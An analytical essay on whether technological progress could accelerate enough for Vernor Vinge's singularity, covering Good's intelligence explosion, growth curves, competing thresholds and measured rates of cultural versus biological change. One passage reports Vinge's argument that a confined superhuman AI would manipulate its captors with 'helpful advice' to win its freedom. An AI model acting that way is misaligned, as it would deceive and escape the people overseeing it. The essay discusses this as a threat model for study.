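# Could technological change become fast enough for a Vinge-style singularity?

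## Vinge's claim and the vocabulary of growth

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which technology produces minds greater than human ones, those minds take over the work of making progress, and the models people use to think about the future stop applying. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form. In a 2001 interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and presented the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

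### The 1993 argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

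Vinge was confident partly because he saw four routes, any one of which would be enough. But a long stall in computer hardware would hold back all four. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in notes he added to a reprint in 2003, he conceded that the biological route also depends on it indirectly (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*).

Hardware was also Vinge's main evidence for a date. He extrapolated from its performance, which had followed what he called "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable in 2003, and Vinge (2010) repeated it in a talk to AI researchers. As of October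 2026, a little over four years of that range remain.

Hardware trends can be used to estimate when machines of a given power will exist. Predicting when a superhuman mind will exist also requires knowing how much computing power a mind needs, and in 1992 experts disagreed widely about that. Vinge described a workshop held that August by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away (between 2002 and 2032). Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings, or twenty years. Closing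 a gap of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, which would delay parity until about 2058.

Vinge's own range is almost the same as the majority's. That is a little odd, because he also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. On that reasoning, if hardware matched the brain only near the late end of the majority's range, the event would come after 2030. By 2003 he considered software the strongest objection to the whole idea, because engineers might have all the computing power they need and never learn how to organise it to produce superhuman behaviour.

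Vinge argued that once such a mind exists, it does the research, so progress speeds up and produces even greater minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared the jump in speed with the one from natural selection to human thought, and he believed that competition would keep anyone from stopping it. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he called his claim "very narrow" because if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to suppose that smarter ones will soon follow. His argument depends mostly on that small leap, and in 1993 he did little to defend it beyond writing that there was "little doubt" about it.

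Vinge did not specify a rate for this change, though he expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. In the 2003 notes he allowed for both a "hard takeoff", a transition of a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" of decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, gave shorter figures, perhaps under 100 hours for the hard version and years for the soft one. He would have counted a transition at any of these speeds as the Singularity, because he defined the event by its cause and treated its speed as a consequence he could only guess at.

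### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that humanity appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge credited the word to von Neumann, but Ulam was summarizing the conversation without quotation marks, so his sentence doesn't show which of the two men chose it.

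Vinge noticed that Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, whereas for himself "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb, much like the golden age without further progress that Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969. Speed of thought alone did not impress him much. He called a mind of human quality that merely runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

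Other people blurred the distinction between Ulam's idea and Vinge's early on. In a 1989 story by M. Stiegler in *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. The character credits Vinge, but this is Ulam's idea. The two ideas call for different evidence. Enough acceleration in medicine, energy and transport would satisfy Ulam's version. A civilisation could double its output every year and still not meet Vinge's, so long as people of ordinary intelligence did all the thinking. A machine that clearly surpassed every human researcher would matter a great deal on Vinge's version, even in a year when the growth statistics looked normal.

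The mechanism behind Vinge's "small leap" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had needed billions of years to produce a baby and had spent only about a million of them on human forms. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton and better for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science had before. Good guessed that the date would be 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave the machines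 fantastically useful for retrieving information but uninspired, but he thought a ceiling was unlikely.

Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the sequence into a short deduction. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and 1978 had already passed uneventfully, but the missed dates do not refute the deduction.

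The deduction does have a gap, because Good's premises imply that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself, and call the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time stays at five years, capability doubles every five years indefinitely, which is fast but familiar. If each generation takes half as long as the one before (5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25), an unlimited number of generations fits inside ten years. If instead the gains shrink, so that the first successor is 100% better, the next 50% and the next 25%, capability levels off below five times its starting value, however many machines follow. Machines design better machines in all three cases, but only the case where the generation time halves is an explosion in any strict sense.

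### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional change per unit of time. Something that goes from 100 to 107 in a year has grown by 7%. The doubling time is how long the quantity would take to double if it kept growing at its current rate. It is roughly 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, so something growing at 7% a year doubles about every ten years.

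Growth is exponential when the growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, is constant. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, describes exponential growth. Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate rises without limit. One kind of super-exponential growth is hyperbolic growth, which in its simplest form follows C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. The table compares the hyperbolic quantity 100/(10 − t) with an exponential one that also starts at 10 and doubles every five years.

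| Year (t) | Hyperbolic: 100/(10 − t) | Its growth rate at that moment | Time until it next doubles | Exponential: doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% a year | 5 years | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20% a year | 2.5 years | 20 |
| 7.5 | 40 | 40% a year | 1.25 years | 28 |
| 8.75 | 80 | 80% a year | 0.625 years | 34 |
| 10 | no value | no value | no value | 40 |

For the first five years an observer would have trouble telling the two apart. At t = 2.5 the exponential quantity is slightly ahead, at 14.1 against 13.3 for the hyperbolic one, and at t = 5 both stand at 20. After that they separate quickly, because the exponential quantity keeps growing at about 14% a year while the growth rate of the hyperbolic one rises in proportion to its size. Even accurate data can therefore fit either curve if they cover only a short period.

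The hyperbolic doublings take 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 years, as in the halving version of Good's loop. No matter how many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds ten years. The quantity grows without bound as t approaches 10, and at t = 10 the formula involves division by zero. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the curve itself determines its date.

An exponential curve has no such date. Any five-year stretch of the one in the table looks the same as any other once the vertical scale is adjusted to fit. The "knee" where an exponential chart seems to turn upward moves when the vertical scale changes. A quantity that doubles every day becomes enormous within a few months, but its value is finite on every day, and no day is more special than another. So growth with a constant doubling time, however short, never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense.

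Shrinking doubling times produce a finite-time singularity only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. If the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 5/2, the third 5/3, and so on, the growth rate rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the sum of the doubling times also grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite on every date.

Vinge used growth terms loosely in 1993. He wrote of "an exponential runaway", but if successors arrive on ever shorter time scales and each is a comparable improvement on the last, growth is faster than exponential, whether or not it has a finite-time singularity. He was more careful in a September 2005 talk, where he explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics by analogy, for a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". No physical quantity reaches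 infinity, so when a hyperbolic curve fits real data, the sensible reading is that whatever produced the curve must change before t*. The formula alone does not show whether that change is a breakthrough or a collapse.

Vinge's hardware argument does not require faster-than-exponential growth. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) considered that exponential growth may collapse, level off, or continue. For the Singularity, he required only that hardware growth continue "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". An ordinary exponential trend can carry a technology past a threshold of capability, and any runaway growth would begin after that point.

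Even that much depends on what software can do with more powerful hardware. The 2003 notes include a half-joking rule that Vinge called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this rule, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If the rule held, each doubling of hardware power would add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear improvement in software, whose growth rate would steadily fall. A growth figure therefore means little unless we know whether it measures transistors, the abilities of the software that runs on them, or the output of the whole economy.

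Whether technological change could become fast enough for Vinge's Singularity depends on how fast it would need to be, how fast it is now by existing measurements, and what could raise today's rates if they are too low. Vinge named a cause and a range of dates, but no required rate.

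## What would count as reaching the threshold

"Fast enough for a singularity" can refer to four different thresholds. The first is a level of capability, reached when machines out-think people. The second is a rate of change, such as world output growing by 30% a year. The third is a feedback condition, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The fourth is a pace beyond which people can no longer predict what is coming or adapt to it. Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings, although the world could cross some of these thresholds without crossing the others.

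*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) collected comments on Vinge's idea, including one in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create superhuman AI. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond a certain point we can foresee almost nothing. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He thought this was a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

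The writer Damien Broderick, another commenter, passed on a different list from the researcher Anders Sandberg. In the Transcension, people turn into something more than human and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is where the S-shaped curve of progress is steepest and starts to flatten. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can't understand much of what is going on. The Inflexion Point is an odd threshold, because on a standard S-curve the percentage growth rate falls from the start, even while the yearly gains are still getting larger. Nobody could confirm that progress had passed it until the gains had begun to shrink.

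### Minds that surpass human ones

The strictest capability threshold is Good's ultraintelligent machine. Testing for one would require comparing a machine with the best people in every field. A narrower test would cover only the design of better machines, the activity on which Good's deduction depends.

We also have to decide whom the machine must surpass. In the email discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan argued that companies are already superintelligences. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one, and its chief executive's decisions rest on far more analysis than one person could keep in mind. He wrote that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity has already happened. Vinge listed a similar scenario, "Metaman", in which people and their machines together make up a superhuman entity,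 and he recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought that version had arrived centuries ago. Vinge (2005) described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

If organisations count, we have already passed the threshold, and it can't explain any future change. It makes more sense to compare machines with the laboratories, firms and research fields that produce progress now. If a machine outperformed any single chemist but added little to what the world's chemists achieve together, chemistry would keep advancing at about its present speed.

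The test should also measure what the whole system accomplishes. In his replies to commenters, Vinge imagined a superhuman creature whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person but had extraordinarily good intuition, because it was supported by an enormous amount of unconscious processing. An interviewer who talked only to the self-aware part might conclude that the creature wasn't superhuman.

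### Numbers for a required rate

Vinge's 1993 paper contains one figure that could pass for a required rate. Vinge wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Read literally, a million years of progress in a hundred years is a 10,000-fold speed-up. But he almost certainly meant the figure to convey how remote these developments felt, not to estimate how long they would take at the old pace. He put the phrase in quotation marks himself, and it seems to come from science fiction, whose writers, he remarked, could once set such fantasies millions of years in the future.

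Hanson summarised the same expectation by saying Vinge thought that what most people consider possible over a billion years was likely within a few years. Taken literally, that is a speed-up by a factor of a few hundred million, more than ten thousand times the figure from Vinge's own sentence.

Recent benchmarks are much lower. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought used the phrase "a century in a decade" for a tenfold speed-up in technological progress. Researchers who study AI and the economy call growth explosive when world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate of about 3%. The two benchmarks match only if output keeps pace with technology. A tenfold rise is a convenient choice because it is too large to mistake for an ordinary boom, but nothing in either definition makes ten more significant than eight or fifteen.

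In the 1998 email discussion, Hanson considered an economy in which computing power had become the dominant input and kept growing at its existing rate. He estimated that such an economy would double about every two years, or grow about 41% a year, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for the scenario Vinge described. On Hanson's reading, an economy could therefore comfortably exceed the threshold for explosive growth and still fall short of Vinge's.

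The table converts these benchmarks into doubling times for world output, assuming that output now grows by 3% a year and that its growth would speed up as much as technological change does.

| Benchmark | Speed-up over the recent pace | World output doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, 3% a year | none | 23 years |
| Explosive growth, 30% a year | about 10 times | 2.6 years |
| "A century in a decade" | 10 times | 2.3 years |
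| Hanson's computer-driven economy | about 12 times | 2 years |
| "A million years" in a century | 10,000 times | 20 hours |

The first three benchmarks above the recent rate are close together, but the literal reading of Vinge is far higher. Farms and factories can't plausibly double in less than a day, though a quantity made only of software might.

The baseline for calling growth extreme is arbitrary too. In the exchange between Finney and colleagues, Hanson noted that rates of progress had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years even though the brains responsible had not become faster. To someone in an early farming society, growth of 3% a year would have seemed at least as extreme as 30% seems now. Humanity reached 3% without creating any mind greater than its own. A high growth rate is therefore evidence for Vinge's Singularity only if we also know what is causing the growth.

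### Improvements that speed up the next one

A process crosses the feedback threshold when each improvement shortens the wait for another improvement of the same size, whatever the present rate of improvement. Some writers include this feedback in the definition of a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

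An observer could test for feedback by timing successive doublings of some measure of capability and checking whether each took less time than the one before. But outside help can produce the same pattern. If a laboratory keeps doubling its staff and budget, capability may double sooner each time for that reason alone. The observer would have to work out how much of the speed-up came from the improved machines and how much from the extra people and money.

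The condition can hold long before growth looks unusual. The hyperbolic quantity in the previous section's table grew by only 10% a year at the start, but its doubling time was already shrinking. Hanson's computer-driven economy grows at 41% a year but never meets the condition, because its doubling time stays at two years.

Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity, from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth, and concluded that even small increasing returns generally lead to radical growth. (Returns are increasing when doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output.) If he is right, whether the feedback exists matters more in the long run than today's growth rate. The date would still be uncertain, because weak feedback with long cycles could take centuries to produce radical growth.

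Sandberg also found that extremely rapid growth would become likely if people could copy mental capital, as they could with AI or with brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on a computer. This wouldn't require a mind greater than a human one. A billion cheap copies of a competent engineer might be enough for explosive growth. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge wrote that people who moved their minds onto faster computers would not become much greater within themselves, though to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". This supports judging capability by the performance of the whole group, since a billion tireless engineers could outperform any existing laboratory even if none of them was a genius.

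### The limits of prediction and adaptation

Vinge took the word "singularity" partly from physics. In his 2005 slides, he described a singularity in physics as a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is less predictable than what came before. He had told commenters in 1998 that the worst thing about the word was that it falsely suggested something going infinite, and that he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative.

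People disagree about how much predictability would be lost. *Event Horizon Thesis*, by steven0461 on the discussion site LessWrong, sets out an argument for a strong limit on prediction. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. That is a good reason to doubt that people could predict its every action, but it doesn't follow that they could predict nothing. For example, a weak chess player can't foresee a champion's moves but can still be confident that the champion will win.

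Hal Finney made a similar point about insects, which believers in the strong limit like to compare with us. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but because it avoids large animals, it responds correctly to the occasional person who tries to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have even thrived around people. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the rest.

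Hanson rejected the image of a wall. He saw "no sharp horizon" in the future, only a fog of possibilities that thickens with distance, as it always has, and he thought new kinds of minds might thicken it somewhat further. He also thought the comparison with animals was misleading. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, but people have general language and can reason about kinds of minds they have never met. He complained that many capable people had stopped thinking past a certain point because of the word "unknowable". Bostrom shared this worry, because people would have no reason to try to steer the aftermath if they could know nothing about it.

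Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he said that Hanson's more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He was willing to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had the stronger case. Vinge also wrote that if the transition is slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death, which could hardly be true unless some of the speculation had a chance of being right.

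The mild claim is compatible with expecting an enormous change. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* says people can be confident that the consequences will be profound while having no idea what they will be. But the claim makes a poor threshold. In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, posted to the Extropians list, den Otter (1998) quoted Michael Lorrey's objection that as people amplify their own intelligence, they will also see further ahead, so the singularity is always in the future and nobody reaches it. The nearest thing to a workable test would be to record how far ahead skilled forecasters do better than chance, and to set the threshold where that distance falls below, for example, one year. But short-term movements in share prices arguably meet this threshold already, and nobody considers the stock market a singularity.

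A threshold set by how fast society can adapt sounds more concrete. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, so that some people pushed ahead while others hung back, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the speed at which society absorbs change has long held growth back.

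It is also unclear what to measure. Vinge had listed the faster spread of ideas as a symptom of the approaching Singularity. He used to think easily of ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. Finney's shear would show up as a growing backlog of unused ideas. If both a shorter and a longer delay before ideas are taken up can be signs of the same threshold, we can't tell from the delay alone whether we are near it.

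### Three cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose engineers develop mature nanotechnology, machines that can assemble almost any product from its molecules, but nobody creates a superintelligence. Bostrom expected progress in that world to be very fast by present standards. He still didn't think there would be a singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments at that scale would remain extremely hard, and it would presumably take years before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed and also predicted that the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Such a world might grow explosively for a while and so pass a test based on rate, but neither Bostrom nor Vinge would call it a singularity without a superintelligence.

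Vinge's 1993 sketch of a future without a Singularity follows the same logic. In it, hardware performance begins to level off in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex design work that further improvement requires. They have some very powerful machines but cannot push them further. Digital signal processing becomes so good that it seems analogue, but nothing ever "wakes up". The result is much like Stent's golden age. Someone who watched only the growth rate might find the early part of this age encouraging, even though the feedback had already failed.

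Vinge took seriously the possibility that people will never learn to manage the complexity of software. In September 1998 he ranked it the second most probable scenario, behind a very hard takeoff. In a 2005 talk, he listed signs of this failure, including large software projects collapsing, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research. In 1998 he had also suggested watching how programmers build their largest systems. He would bet against the Singularity if they kept using deterministic software engineering, but thought it was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Today's large neural networks, which engineers train on data without writing out each rule, fit his description of the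 less predictable methods fairly well. This is evidence against one route to stagnation, but it doesn't show that the networks can do the design work.

A superintelligence sealed off so completely that none of its results get out would not amount to a Singularity, because Vinge defined the Singularity by the progress that superhuman minds bring about. Technology outside would advance no faster than before, and people there could predict their future about as well as they ever could. There may be feedback inside the machine, but only if it can redesign itself.

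The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge didn't believe the confinement would hold. He asked his readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do five years of thinking in less than three minutes of the captors' time, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. Even if the confinement held, the machine would contribute to progress once people acted on its results, so the Singularity could begin while the machine was still confined.

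These cases all suggest that capability is the threshold closest to Vinge's meaning, provided that the new minds take part in making progress. Vinge told Bostrom that Verticality was only "a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Hanson concluded with some exasperation that Vinge's views about speed were not part of his concept, and that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

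Hanson argued that the timing made Vinge's claim radical. Most thoughtful people, he said, would accept that superhuman AI may well appear at some point in the next billion years and that its world is hard for us to picture. The rate of change is also by far the easiest of the four thresholds to measure, because statisticians already publish yearly estimates of world output, while capability has to be tested one field at a time and a test of feedback has to separate causes that usually rise together. Vinge offered one analogy from which a rate might be inferred, his comparison with natural selection.

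## Technological change compared with biological evolution

### Vinge's argument from natural selection

Vinge wrote that animals can adapt to problems and invent things, but often no faster than natural selection can do its work. In natural selection, "the world acts as its own simulator". A slightly deeper beak, for example, is tested by whether the finch that has it breeds or starves. People can simulate the world in their heads, so an engineer can reject a bad bridge design before anyone builds it. Vinge thought this ability lets people solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection". He expected machines to run the same sort of simulation at much higher speeds, and concluded that we are entering a regime as different from our human past as we are from the lower animals.

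Some of these premises are about mechanism. Natural selection tests a design by building it and letting it live or die, while people can test designs in thought. Few would dispute either point. The other premises are about speed: thinking is thousands of times faster than natural selection, and machines will think faster than people by some large factor that Vinge left open. The gain in speed from animals to people came from a new mechanism, but in the step from people to machines, as Vinge describes it, the same mechanism only runs faster. He doubted that speed alone would be enough, which was the point of his question about the dog's mind. For the next step to be as large as the last, machines would probably also have to think in ways that people can't, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that.

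In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compared how many events can happen in sequence in different processes. Perhaps 100 million to 100 billion generations separate a person from their ancestors at the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. People talking continuously for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would have made about a trillion remarks. A computer processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion steps in a day. But each step is a simple operation, while a generation tests many whole animals at once. If simulating one design took a trillion steps, the processor would get through a hundred designs a day.

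Vinge gave no source for the figure of "thousands of times". Elsewhere in the paper, he compared the Internet to the biosphere, seen as a data processor, and estimated that the Internet was a million times faster. Both numbers look like guesses. Researchers have since measured how fast human artefacts and animal bodies change, which allows a rough check.

### Rates of change in artefacts and animals

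Biologists often measure the speed of evolution in darwins. A trait that changes by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years changes at a rate of one darwin. The rate is the natural logarithm of the trait's later average divided by its earlier one, divided by the interval in millions of years. If the average beak size in a population grows from 10 to 10.2 millimetres in a year, the logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0198, and dividing by one millionth gives 19,800 darwins. Rates this high are normal over short intervals because the unit scales a year's change up to a million years, and beaks could not keep growing that fast for that long.

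Another unit, the haldane, measures how many standard deviations a trait changes per generation. Archaeologists often don't report standard deviations, and it isn't clear how long a generation of pots would be. So in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012) used darwins to compare 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates in animal bodies. The artefacts included stone points, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and pit houses, and each rate was for one dimension, such as length or thickness. The animal rates came from living and fossil populations, excluding animals in laboratories and in places that people had disturbed.

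It wasn't obvious in advance that artefacts would change faster than animals. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while finches on the Galápagos Islands change measurably from one year to the next. In Perreault's raw data, artefacts changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and animals at 3,187. But these averages combine changes measured over very different lengths of time, and measured rates depend heavily on that length.

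Suppose potters make their pots 2% thicker one year and 2% thinner the next. The rate of change is about 20,000 darwins in either year but almost zero over the two years together, because the changes nearly cancel out. Many traits also stop changing once they work well. A bowl, for example, can only become so thick before it is useless. The total change levels off while the interval keeps growing, so the average rate falls.

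To compare rates over equal time intervals, Perreault fitted one line for artefacts and another for animals. The artefact line is ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 × ln(interval), with the interval in millions of years. When the interval is ten times longer, the typical artefact rate falls to about a quarter and the typical animal rate to about a sixth. The 50-year figures in the table are calculated from these lines, and Perreault reported the other rates.

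| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio | Typical change in an artefact | Typical change in an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 50 years | about 2,100 | about 650 | 3.2 | 11% | 3% |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.9 | 5.7 | 42% | 6% |

Artefacts change faster than organisms, and their lead grows with time, but the ratios are far below the thousands Vinge described. Even if we extended both lines to the age of the universe, which is unrealistic, they would be only about 140-fold apart.

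Measured rates of change are lower over longer intervals, which also makes recent change seem faster than it is. Old remains decay, so archaeologists' older samples tend to be further apart in time. In Perreault's fit of rate against artefact age, typical rates from 100 years ago are about three times those from 10,000 years ago. Some of that difference may be real, but the longer gaps between older samples could produce the same pattern even if the pace of change had never varied.

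Peter Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, listed other reasons for caution: we have better records of the recent past, more people are alive to invent things, and we have no objective rule for deciding which innovations are important enough to count. Turney still believed that cultural evolution was accelerating. He proposed measuring how quickly new technologies make old ones obsolete, which avoids counting innovations, though he admitted that the lifetime of a technology is hard to define.

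Other features of the data make culture look slower than it is. When artefacts at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or new people moved in. Perreault used only populations that stayed in one place, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes. His method also can't capture the arrival of a new kind of tool. Replacing bows with guns is a much bigger change than any change in the length of an arrowhead, but it doesn't appear in a series of arrowhead lengths.

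### Songs, novels, cars and finches

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published a similar comparison for modern culture. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they studied 17,094 songs from the American singles chart between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008. They treated each collection as a population and tracked many traits, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars, "grief and sorrow" in novels, and medical subjects in the articles. They compared these populations with animals that biologists had followed in the wild for decades, including Darwin's finches, the scarlet tiger moth and a snail. They measured rates of change in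 haldanes.

The cultural rates were about the same as those of many of the animals. The researchers attributed this to "the action of some constraining force", as quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. Leroi thought this force was mostly our love of the familiar. Listeners tire of guitar rock, it disappears from the charts for a while, and then it sounds fresh again and comes back. Because of such reversals, as in the example of the potters, a lot of change from year to year can add up to very little over fifty years.

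Biologists had picked these animals in the hope of watching evolution happen, and Lambert's team thought their rates of change were close to the upper limit for organic evolution. When the pressure is strong, natural selection can change a species in a handful of generations. *Wild animals are evolving faster than anybody thought* (Bonnet, 2022) mentions peppered moths that changed colour in response to air pollution, elephants that lost their tusks because of poaching, and fish that became resistant to toxic chemicals.

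In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected to the choice of animals because they produce a new generation about once a year. He thought culture's rate of change should instead be compared with the rate expected for the biology of a species with a generation time like ours. Leroi replied that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, and since writing and releasing a song takes about a year, a one-year generation is a fair match. Leroi agreed that even the slowest-evolving objects in his data change faster than human biology.

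Perreault had already tried a correction of this kind in his 2012 paper, using 20 years as the length of a human generation. His coefficients imply that artefacts change roughly 35 to 40 times as much in a human generation as animals do in one of their own. This figure is rough because the standard errors he printed for the analysis don't match its significance levels. The gap is much larger than a factor of 1.5, but far smaller than a factor of thousands.

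Perreault's question is the better one for testing Vinge's claim, because the relevant comparison is between human thought and natural selection acting on humans. If the climate turns colder, people can sew warmer coats before the next winter, or their descendants can slowly evolve to cope with the cold. But neither study measures how long it takes to solve a problem. Pop songs in 2010 were not better solutions to some problem than pop songs in 1960, and the best thickness for a cooking pot may hardly change in a thousand years.

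Population genetics gives a more direct estimate. Yudkowsky cites a standard approximation in which a gene that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N individuals. For a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is 875 generations, or about 17,500 years for humans. If people could invent a tool with the same benefit and spread it within ten years, they would be 1,750 times faster. So Vinge's "thousands of times" is reasonable for some problems, even though the sizes of artefacts change only a few times faster than the sizes of animals. But his figure depends on the long human generation, since bacteria that divide every twenty minutes go through 875 generations in twelve days.

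### Computer performance in darwins

Lambert's team had no data on computers or mobile phones, but Leroi told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly prove to evolve very fast compared with organic traits. If computer performance doubles every two years, its natural logarithm rises by about 0.347 a year, a rate of about 347,000 darwins. That is about 16 times Perreault's one-year rate for artefacts and about 24 times his rate for animals.

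The gap becomes much larger over longer intervals, because steady doubling gives the same rate over any interval, whereas the rates for artefacts and animals fall as the interval lengthens. If computer performance kept doubling every two years for fifty years, its rate would be about 165 times the typical artefact rate over the same interval and about 530 times the animal rate. No single ratio is correct, because the ratio depends on the interval we choose.

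A more serious problem is that arrowhead length and computing speed are different kinds of trait. An arrowhead that is too long flies badly, so its makers keep the length near a useful value. Computer designers want as much speed as they can get for a given price and power supply. A fairer comparison would use the performance of other artefacts, such as the range of a bow or the load a cart can carry. Even then, the result would depend on what we measured. If a pot grows without changing shape, its volume changes three times as fast as its height when both rates are measured in darwins.

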